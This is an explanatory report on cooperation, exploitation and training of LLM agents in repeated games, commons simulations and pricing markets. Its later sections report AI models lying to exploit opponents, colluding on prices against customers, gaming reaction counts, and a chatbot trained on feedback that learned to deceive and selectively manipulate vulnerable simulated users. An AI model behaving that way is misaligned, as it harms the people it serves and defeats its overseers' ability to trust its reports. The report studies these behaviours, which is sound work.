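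Simulated partners can also be unusually helpful. The Benjamin who played with the trained Ethan admitted that he was overthinking and suggested the timer. Many slow players would be less cooperative. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) uses a helpful partner on purpose. A student model learns to solve maths problems by talking to a teacher model that has information such as the correct answer. After training, the student also used feedback better on coding problems and made fewer premature attempts when a task was unclear. In a forum, though, people giving feedback may be wrong, disagree with each other or have no time to explain.

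The scenes are also short. A buyer that bluffs about its budget never meets the same seller again, so the lie has no later consequences. In the students' project, Joost would remember being lied to. To teach agents about such consequences, researchers have tried training them in repeated social dilemmas, including with a method called Advantage Alignment.

A model judge may score dialogues differently from people, so Wang and colleagues asked three people to check the automatic scores for 100 dialogues. The human and automatic ratings correlated at 0.93 for goal achievement, 0.95 for relationship change and 0.82 for single turns. This is good evidence that the judge rates transcripts much as people do.

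But those people estimated how much Benjamin liked Ethan by reading what a model had written for Benjamin, without taking part themselves. A real person can write "no problem" while deciding to avoid the other player next time, and a model or human reader might not notice. In the Reddit experiment, people who reflected on their behaviour in conversation later behaved no better than those who hadn't.

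A judge that agrees with people on ordinary transcripts may also become less accurate as training continues. An agent that practises against one model and learns from another's ratings may find phrases that work on both models but not on people. Meta's character model showed this pattern when its win rate under the reward model rose but its usage fell in the live test.

A test with people need not be very large. Suppose an untrained agent reaches its goal in 50% of conversations and a trained one in 59%, a difference close to SocialRL's average gain. By the rule of thumb used earlier for forum threads, detecting that difference would take about 490 conversations with each agent, if every conversation involved a different person. Participants could also say whether they felt misled and whether they would want to work with the same agent again.

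## Do LLM agents cooperate in repeated interaction without further training?

Members of a forum or project team meet repeatedly, unlike the buyer and sellers in the price negotiation, so each can reward or punish what the others did before. An LLM agent with fixed weights can do this if its input includes a record of earlier rounds. In tests, agents often cooperated with a partner they would face again, but much less when partners kept changing. Shared resources often collapsed when one agent had more power than the rest or when the resources were scarce.

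### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Leila adds a second agent to the students' chat, and every day each agent can either help check the draft (cooperate) or leave the work to the other (defect). The table uses the traditional payoffs, as does *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

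| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, an agent always earns more by defecting. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent defects. But when both defect, they get 1 each, and they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

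Repetition adds a future to lose. Let δ be the discount per round, which can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. The two possible returns are:

Always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

Defect from now on: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A defector gains 2 points in the current round and loses 2 in every later round, so each round must count at least half as much as the one before it.

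Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It did particularly well in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gains 2 points in that round and loses 3 in the next, so deterring a single defection requires a δ of at least 2/3. But a partner who defects once by mistake can restore cooperation.

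The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so cooperation in the round before can't be rewarded, and so on back to the first round. The students' deadline on day 42 is this kind of ending. Without a known ending, repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual defection is also stable, because the best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect.

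### Ten rounds with the same partner

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models that are now several generations old. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and its partner got 0. The models played ten rounds and saw the full history before each choice.

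GPT-4 began by cooperating but was unforgiving. Against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in every round after the first. It earned 90 points and the program earned 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated from the second round on, it would have earned 72 and the program 82. Defecting earned GPT-4 more only because the program never retaliated, and a person would probably have stopped cooperating after a round or two.

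GPT-4 had a different problem in a game about taking turns. Both players scored only if they chose the same option, but each preferred a different one. Against a program that alternated between the two, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and so missed half the points. When the researchers asked, it correctly predicted the program's next move from the fifth round on, but it started taking turns only when they had it make this prediction before each choice.

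The researchers then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. The step clearly improved coordination in the turn-taking game and slightly increased mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though people's scores in the latter did not change significantly. A prompt can therefore improve how a model plays with people without further training, at least over ten rounds. If the students' agent always schedules meetings at Marit's preferred time, prompting it to predict how the others will respond may help more than giving it a longer history.

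### Repetition compared with other ways to support cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

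In single rounds, the newer models almost always defected. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players get new partners each round but can see what those partners did before. In a fuller version they also see how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
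- Mediation: players can let a third party choose for them, according to rules that everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the terms for mediation and contracts. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones.

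| Mechanism | Average over all models | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition recovered more than half of what the players would otherwise have lost by defecting. In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, so the gap in results between repetition and reputation reflects how the models played. When partners changed, the models were less likely to cooperate with a player who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. A large forum is more like the reputation games than the repeated ones, because an agent may meet a different member in every thread.

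The near-perfect scores in the last column come from a simulation that changed only how common each model was, much as users might switch to a better product. No model's weights changed, so the scores don't show that any agent learned to cooperate. A student project can't replace its members in this way. Contracts worked because the game's software enforced the payments. If the students' agent and Leila's agent agreed to share the checking, someone would have to build software to enforce the agreement.

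Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation in the repeated game hardly changed. Their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 also give a threshold of 0.5, so theory predicts cooperation throughout that range. Testing whether the models stop cooperating below 0.5 would be more revealing. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't adjust to the chance of another round or to the approach of the last round.

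### Sharing a lake

Cooperation is harder in groups, because one member's overuse of a shared resource harms everyone. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced *GovSim*, a simulation in which five LLM agents fish from a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

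Five agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each catch 12, the lake falls to 40 tons in the first month and recovers to only 80. In the second month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40, which leaves only 8 tons for each agent in the third. Each agent would catch a total of 32 tons, compared with 120 tons over a year of catching 10 a month.

GPT-4o, the best model at the time, sustained the resource for twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and most of the smaller models never did. When the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%, though in some runs the other four agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

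Part of the agents' difficulty was working out the consequences of their actions. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the largest sustainable catch and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Groups then survived four months longer on average. They describe this as moral reasoning about what would happen if everybody did the same. But much of the gain may have come from the agents no longer having to calculate the sustainable catch themselves.

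Newer studies use different rules, so their survival rates don't show how much models have improved since 2024. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four equal agents share a pool of money for up to twelve rounds. Five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, survived every run. But the temptation to take money was much weaker than in GovSim. An agent that took $3 earned 1 point, but every agent, including the taker, lost 0.75 points because the pool was smaller, so the taker gained only 0.25 points overall.

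Borah then made one agent a "king", who chose after the others and could take everything that was left. GPT-4o still survived all five runs, but GPT-5 survived none and lasted 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-4o-mini as king took 96% of the remaining pool, and the game ended after one round. All four agents in a game ran on the same model, so the difference came from the king's position. A forum agent that can delete posts, or a project agent that has the final edit, holds a similar position. Its good behaviour when all agents have equal power is weak evidence of how it would use that position.

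### Agents that make their own rules

People who share a resource often agree on rules and punish those who break them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents do this in a version of the lake game. Five agents could propose laws as short computer programs, vote on them and were governed by the results. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

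When there was enough fish for everyone, nobody starved in any of the twelve rounds in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75.0% of runs with them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the rates were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Adding a shared reserve of 100 units raised the rate with laws to 27.5%, mainly because the agents then passed laws to redistribute the reserve.

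In the scarce lake, agents often proposed removing a member as a remedy but rarely voted for it. To see why, Rehm replayed one such law. It received 8% of votes when the ballot preview named the agent who would have to leave, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. A group of agents can therefore approve a rule that it would reject if it saw who would be harmed.

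Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied norms that agents write in ordinary language. Their agents fished without being told the formula that linked effort to payoff. They could see how well some of the others were doing, give up some of their own payoff to punish others, propose a norm and vote on the proposals. The software gave the winning norm to everyone for the next round. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

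The researchers removed these channels to see which ones mattered. Groups that could neither see others' results nor vote lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Seeing others' results alone raised this only to 17.6, possibly because agents copied whoever had just made the largest catch, which is a poor guide to what the lake can sustain. Voting alone raised the average to 27.1 rounds, but it did not help every model. With voting alone, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other models.

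Too much restraint could also hurt a group. In a lake where fish reproduced quickly, some groups that began with generous norms caught too little and starved. A student group could make a similar mistake if its agent turned one complaint about reminders into a norm against ever posting them.

### Messages help more reliably than lessons

GovSim's agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found that a single word can be enough for agents to cooperate in a stag hunt, a game in which four hunters do best if they all go after a stag, but a hunter who goes alone gets nothing. Groups of four different models never cooperated without communication, but cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could send one word first.

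Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma because a player in a stag hunt gains nothing by breaking a promise that the others keep. The same researchers also tested messages in a ten-round game in which four players contributed to a shared fund and could pay to punish each other. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6, so each token returned only 0.4 tokens to its giver if the fund was split equally, as is usual. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5, because players who announced that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4, each token returned its full value to its giver, contributions reached 100%, and payoffs rose slightly.

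Madmoun and Lahlou also tested whether experience would help. Before the ten-round game, some groups played a series of simpler ones, starting with a three-round prisoner's dilemma. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons, and the software added them to the players' next prompts. These groups earned 27.4% less than groups that went straight to the final game.

No weights changed, so this was a failure of in-context adaptation. The agents had learned from very short games that cooperation was hopeless, and they applied this lesson to a longer game where cooperation could have worked. When the researchers replaced the lessons with empty advice, such as "consider the options carefully", average payoffs rose from 153.6 to 251.1. Groups that had played no earlier games averaged 211.7, so the earlier games themselves had done no harm. An agent that writes its own notes in a forum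 could make the same error if it concluded from one hostile thread that members never respond to polite requests.

### Familiar games, sensitive prompts and short memories

The prisoner's dilemma is so famous that a model may recall advice about it instead of working out what to do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that strategies such as tit-for-tat appear often in training data. They also gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. Replacing all the names in the code with meaningless ones lowered the accuracy of the best model, o4-mini, only from 87.6% to 84.2%. Its answers depended little on recognising names, though it could still have recognised the structure of a familiar program. A model can also understand a strategy without following it, as GPT-4 did when it predicted its partner's turns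 but ignored them.

Results can also shift with the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 still refused to forgive under most changes of labels and cover story, but it started cooperating again when told that the other player might make mistakes. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* reports that GPT-4 cooperated in a one-round prisoner's dilemma between friends. It reasoned that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship, although having no future rounds is usually a reason to defect. In Rehm's experiment, a single sentence moved agents' support for their own removal between 2.5% and 91%. An agent tested with one prompt may therefore behave quite differently when deployed with another.

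Almost all of these partners were also programs. None of the studies followed agents on a live forum such as Moltbook, which opened to AI agents in 2026. Researchers could use posts there to study whether agents come to treat each other differently over time, but they would have to separate any such change from the effects of owners changing their agents' prompts or models.

What a fixed model learns about its partners lasts only as long as the text that records it. Akata and colleagues reset the prompt between games, so GPT-4 began each one with no memory of the person it had just played. In *CoopEval*, agents could no longer see a defection after three rounds. The harness can store a longer record, but someone has to decide what goes into it. If the students' agent keeps only its latest messages, it may forget by week four that Joost did everyone's share of the measurements in week one,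 and ask him to do more.

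## Does training through repeated interaction teach cooperation?

Training changes an agent's weights, so what it learns about dealing with others lasts beyond the current conversation. In social dilemmas, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly teaches LLM agents to defect, even if they cooperated before training. Methods that account for how partners respond have produced agents that cooperate with each other and stop cooperating with defectors. Almost all of this evidence comes from games between programs, usually with two players.

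### Why ordinary training leads to defection

In the draft-checking game between the students' agent and Leila's, defecting gains an agent 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the average gain is:

2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q

Defecting earns more than cooperating, however often the other agent cooperates. If both agents start by cooperating at random half the time, each averages 2.25 points a day. Defecting earns 3 points on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so their advantages relative to that average are +0.75 and −0.75. The policy gradient therefore makes both agents defect more often, until each earns 1 point a day.

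Each of these updates would have been correct if the partner's policy had stayed the same. A partner that retaliates within the game can lower a defector's reward, and the policy gradient accounts for this. But a partner at the start of training may not retaliate reliably. The gradient also does not account for what happens between games, when a partner that has just lost to a defector updates its own policy and becomes more likely to defect.

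### Three text games

LLMs might avoid this outcome because they have already learned cooperative habits from people. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the draft-checking game. The researchers called the actions A and B and never named the game, so that models would be less likely to recognise it.

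In Split No-Comm, the agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to an agent, and both agents can see all the values. At least one type of item is always worth more to one agent than to the other.

Trust-and-Split adds secrets and conversation. The agents divide ten coins each round, and each agent has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If agent a asks for pₐ coins and agent b for p_b, agent a gets:

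10 × pₐ / max(10, pₐ + p_b)

Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors. If Alice asks for ten coins and Bob for none, she earns 100 points and he earns nothing. Each agent has the winning hand half the time, so if the agent with the winning hand always gets all ten coins this way, both average 50 points a round. If both always ask for ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The game reveals the hands and requests after each round, so an agent can find out that its partner lied and respond in the next round.

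The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a multi-agent version of GRPO, in which each agent maximised its own return. All of the models ended up with the payoffs of greedy play in all three games, although they had all started above that level in the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

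One remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both agents' payoffs. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But against greedy agents they averaged 17.5, while the greedy agents averaged 50.6. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes similar findings from research on moral training, which can make models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit.

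### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

Advantage Alignment teaches an agent to help its partner when their past interaction has gone well for the agent, and to stop when it hasn't. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed it for small neural networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to LLMs. Agent 1 replaces its ordinary advantage at round t with:

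C_t = A¹_t + βγA²_t × Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹_k

- A¹_t is agent 1's own advantage, as in ordinary training.
- A²_t is the partner's advantage in the same round. It is positive if the round went better than expected for the partner.
- The sum adds up agent 1's advantages from earlier rounds. It is positive if the game has gone well for agent 1 so far.
- γ is the discount, which makes recent rounds count for more.
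- β sets the strength of the new term. With β at 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9. Yesterday went well for the students' agent, with an advantage of +1. Today it helps check the draft. Helping has an advantage of −0.5 for the students' agent and +1.5 for Leila's agent. The new term is 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.9, or about 1.2, so the total is +0.7 and training makes helping more likely. If yesterday's advantage had been −1, the total would be −1.7, and training would discourage helping more than it would without the new term.

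The formula also rewards retaliation. If the past sum is negative and an action hurts the partner, the two negatives multiply to a positive. When β was too high, agents learned to increase the new term by making their own advantages negative. The researchers therefore chose the smallest β that reliably steered training away from greedy play.

Advantage Alignment assumes that a partner is more likely to choose an action the more it expects to gain from it, so an agent can influence its partner by making cooperation more rewarding. The method needs the partner's advantages during training, but not afterwards. If Leila's agent came from another company, the students' agent would not normally have access to its rewards, so it could not use the method to keep learning in the chat.

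For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that sums the advantages of all the other agents. It multiplies each of them by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages, so it doesn't track each partner's behaviour separately. If one partner in a group of five does no work and makes that sum negative, the update favours actions that hurt all four of the agent's partners, including those that helped.

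### Payoffs against different partners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment eight times from different random starting points. The table shows average points per round. Where the partners differ, the first number is for the agent named first. The cooperators in Split No-Comm followed a fixed rule, while the cooperators in Trust-and-Split were the agents trained on the sum of both payoffs.

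| Agents | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

A greedy agent earned slightly more than an Advantage Alignment agent when the two played each other, but much less than two Advantage Alignment agents earned together. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents lost the first round to a defector and then defected too. In Trust-and-Split, one trained agent retaliated when its partner temporarily became greedy, then resumed cooperating after the partner did.

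The last row is less encouraging because the trained agents exploited partners that always cooperated, although those partners still did better than greedy agents do with each other. If Marit gives way in every disagreement, an agent with this habit might keep asking her for more.

In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs failed and ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5 points, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The same recipe failed on another model, Olmo3 7B, whose outputs became malformed after about 400 training steps in all three runs, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model.

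The new term was essential in every game, since agents trained the same way without it returned to roughly greedy payoffs. In Split No-Comm, agents also had to practice against older versions of themselves. In Trust-and-Split, they learned only if the software compared games with the same sequence of hands, so that differences in the result came from the agents' actions.

A prompt telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the other two games.

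### Training an opponent to exploit the agent

An agent that does well against familiar opponents may still have a weakness that a new opponent can find. Piche and colleagues tested for this by freezing an agent and training another model to earn as much as possible against it.

A Qwen opponent first trained in Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the opponent began to exploit the larger model. In some games, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-5 nano was also exploitable in a single training run. Both were 2025 models set to low reasoning effort, so more recent models may be harder to fool.

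The researchers repeated the test against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. The new opponents could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate instead. This is stronger evidence than the earlier matches provided, because the new opponents had an incentive to find a weakness. It doesn't rule out exploitation by a stronger model or a different training method.

An opponent can also exploit an agent that keeps learning by influencing what it learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) paired two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One was an ordinary learner that updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The other, the "shaper", updated only after every 100 rounds, so its reward included the effects of its partner's learning.

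Two ordinary learners ended up with 1.00 point each per round. Against an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner earned 0.10, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the other agent cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

The same method can help both sides if the shaper has a different goal. When the shaper received its highest reward for mutual cooperation, every run ended in cooperation, and the ordinary learner earned 2.86 points instead of 1.00.

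Advantage Alignment passed its exploitation test with frozen weights, but an agent in a forum would keep learning. Testing that case would require training a shaper against an Advantage Alignment agent that keeps learning too.

### Learning from a mixture of partners

Cooperation can also arise without a special term in the update if the agent practises with enough different partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple programs with random strategies. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

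The networks weren't told who they were playing and had to work it out from the partner's moves. They learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers identified the partner at the start of each game, or removed the simple programs, the networks learned to defect.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. Varied partners taught a network to identify the strategy it was facing and adapt to it within a game, without changing its weights.
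2. This flexibility made the network exploitable. A new network trained against it learned to extort it, by behaving in a way that made the first network cooperate on unfair terms.
3. When two extortionate networks met, each pushed the other towards more cooperation, and their weight updates reinforced the change.

This explains why identifying the partner prevented cooperation. When the partner's strategy is already known, the network doesn't need to observe and adapt, so the partner's behaviour during the game can't influence it.

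The researchers suggest that the method could scale up to LLMs, which also adapt to text in their context. But they tested only the prisoner's dilemma, with networks far smaller than LLMs. With one of their two training algorithms, some pairs in the third step fell back into mutual defection.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) removed the need to know a partner's rewards in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action, then uses its own reward estimates to judge how good the result would be in the partner's position. It learns a cooperative policy that adds this value to its own and a retaliatory policy that subtracts it, and switches between them according to how the partner behaves. Even with its weights frozen, the agent led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

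The method works only if both sides rank the possible outcomes the same way. If the students' agent judged a daily reminder by what it would want in Tom's position, it might conclude that he likes reminders. Morri and colleagues also limited their tests to two players, so it was always clear who had defected.

### When a team's reward hides who does the work

A shared team reward removes the incentive to gain by hurting a teammate, but it may not teach teamwork. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) applied one training method to several small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The agents moved around simulated worlds by choosing from menus of short tasks, such as picking up an onion. Every agent received the same team reward, but each had its own small set of trainable weights.

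In the game Cleanup, seven agents eat apples that grow only if someone keeps the river clean. The trained team ate about 93 apples per game, up from none before training. Nobody assigned roles, but three agents specialised in eating, three in cleaning, and one hardly moved. When all seven shared one set of trainable weights, they couldn't maintain different roles and ate almost nothing. The researchers examined the roles in detail in only one training run.

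In the cooking game Overcooked, two trained agents delivered 6.8 soups on average, compared with 0.2 for untrained agents with the same menus. But one agent did most of the work, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. They never passed each other ingredients, and each could deliver soups alone. In another kitchen, where neither agent could reach everything it needed, they delivered 7.6 soups together and none alone.

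The third game had seven agents and six patches of apples, and a patch died if the agents ate its last apple. The untrained team destroyed all six patches by about halfway through the game, while the trained team had about 2.5 patches left at the end. Mao and Perrault describe the reward as nearly flat, although it rose 28%, from 76.7 to 98.3 apples. Even that increase gave little indication that some patches had survived.

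The students' grade could hide an idle teammate in the same way. To detect one, the operator could check who edited each section and how often the agent used someone else's work.

### Cooperation with strangers, people and new tasks

All of this is good evidence that agents can learn to cooperate with their training partners. A forum agent would also have to cooperate with partners it hasn't trained with, including people, and in situations unlike its training games.

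The evidence on cooperation with unfamiliar agents is encouraging but limited. Advantage Alignment agents handled defectors, cooperators and newly trained opponents that they had not encountered in training. But when two Advantage Alignment agents played each other, both came from the same training run. Agents from separate runs may negotiate differently, and Piche and colleagues don't report results for games between them.

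Training with more varied partners can help agents work with partners they haven't met. *PopGen* (2026) trained Overcooked agents with a pool of eight partners and varied how many of the eight were distinct. Going from three distinct partners to four improved performance with new partners by 34%. But Overcooked players share a goal, so this result measures coordination when no one can gain by defecting.

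No study described here tested whether an agent trained to cooperate in a social dilemma also cooperates with people. Untrained LLMs would be poor substitutes for people in such a test. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners kept changing. Most of the models cooperated much more than people in both conditions. Qwen cooperated every time, and the largest drop for any model when partners kept changing was from 93% to 88%. An agent trained with such partners could learn to act as if strangers in a forum will cooperate far more often than people usually do.

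There is also little evidence that cooperation transfers to new kinds of task. *MoralReason* (2025) discusses an earlier study in which Tennant and colleagues trained an LLM with moral rewards. Its behaviour carried over to other games, but these were too similar to the training games to show that the model had learned a general principle. Piche and colleagues used separate training settings for each game and do not report testing an agent trained on one game in another. An agent may learn to return a favour when dividing coins but not recognise that helping Ife with her references is the same kind of exchange.

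### Cooperation against outsiders

Two agents that cooperate well with each other may harm someone else by doing so. Suppose the students' agent and Leila's agent earn rewards when each approves the other's edits. They could learn to approve everything without reading it, and the students would get a report full of mistakes.

Economists study this problem in pricing. If two sellers both charge high prices, each earns more than if they compete, but either could gain by undercutting the other. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, and their cooperation means customers pay more. The threat of punishment that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can also sustain high prices, because a seller that undercuts its rival risks a price war.

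*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines autonomous algorithmic collusion as prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without anyone designing them to collude. It cites a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, in which simple reinforcement learning agents learned to set such prices in repeated simulated markets. These agents often needed long training, and competitors may have been able to exploit them, which could limit their use in practice.

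LLMs may make collusion easier. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), earlier experiments found that LLM pricing agents also collude under many different prompts, and may do so faster than reinforcement learning agents. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) had two agents play repeated pricing games and used the results to improve a prompt they shared. The agents could coordinate through the prices they set, without exchanging messages.

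Most of these experiments used simplified markets with identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* examines whether collusion would persist among the more varied agents that real companies use. It also notes that little public market data exists yet because LLM pricing is so recent.

Customers can be harmed even if sellers never make an agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on platforms and sellers that independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of LLM shopping agents. A ban on messages between sellers would not stop this. *Institutional AI* proposes to control collusion through public rules for the agents.

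Punishments and group-level rewards can make collusion unprofitable if they account for the harm to outsiders. Suppose two sellers earn 3 points each at high prices and 1 point each at competitive prices, and their customers lose 6 points in total when prices are high. If each seller's reward also subtracts half of the customers' loss, a seller earns 3 − 3 = 0 points at high prices, less than the 1 point it earns by competing. A fine can have the same effect. If inspectors catch collusion in one round out of ten, the fine has to exceed 20 points to outweigh the extra 2 points that each seller gains per round.

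Both remedies require someone to identify the outsiders and measure their losses. A reward based only on the sellers' combined profit would make the problem worse. In the students' chat, the operator could have Marit check a random sample of the edits the two agents approved and deduct points from both agents for any mistakes she finds. In a public forum, the people harmed may never post, so the operator would have to find out who they are before including their losses in the reward.

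## What goes wrong when an agent is trained on people's reactions?

A reaction is evidence that an agent helped somebody, but training makes the reaction the goal. An agent can learn to exploit the way a system counts reactions. Composer did this with broken tool calls, and AI note writers can do it by deleting notes early. An agent can also learn to exploit the people who react. In experiments, training has taught models to lie to simulated users, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because the model had become too eager to please real users.

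### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. The same model also played the users in four kinds of conversation and supplied their ratings, except when users asked for advice on a risky choice. GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings for those conversations.

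| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to put the user off travelling |
| Advice on a risky choice | Later replies, if they had made the choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
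| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Training ran in rounds. In each round the simulated users rated conversations with the latest model, and the researchers updated it with a method called KTO, which needs only single ratings. For a response y to a prompt x, KTO minimises:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and π_ref is a reference version of the model. The term z measures how far the model has drifted from that version overall, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of this training.

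In those runs every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers ran the therapy conversations again with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful treatment could win their approval, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The others came across as independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

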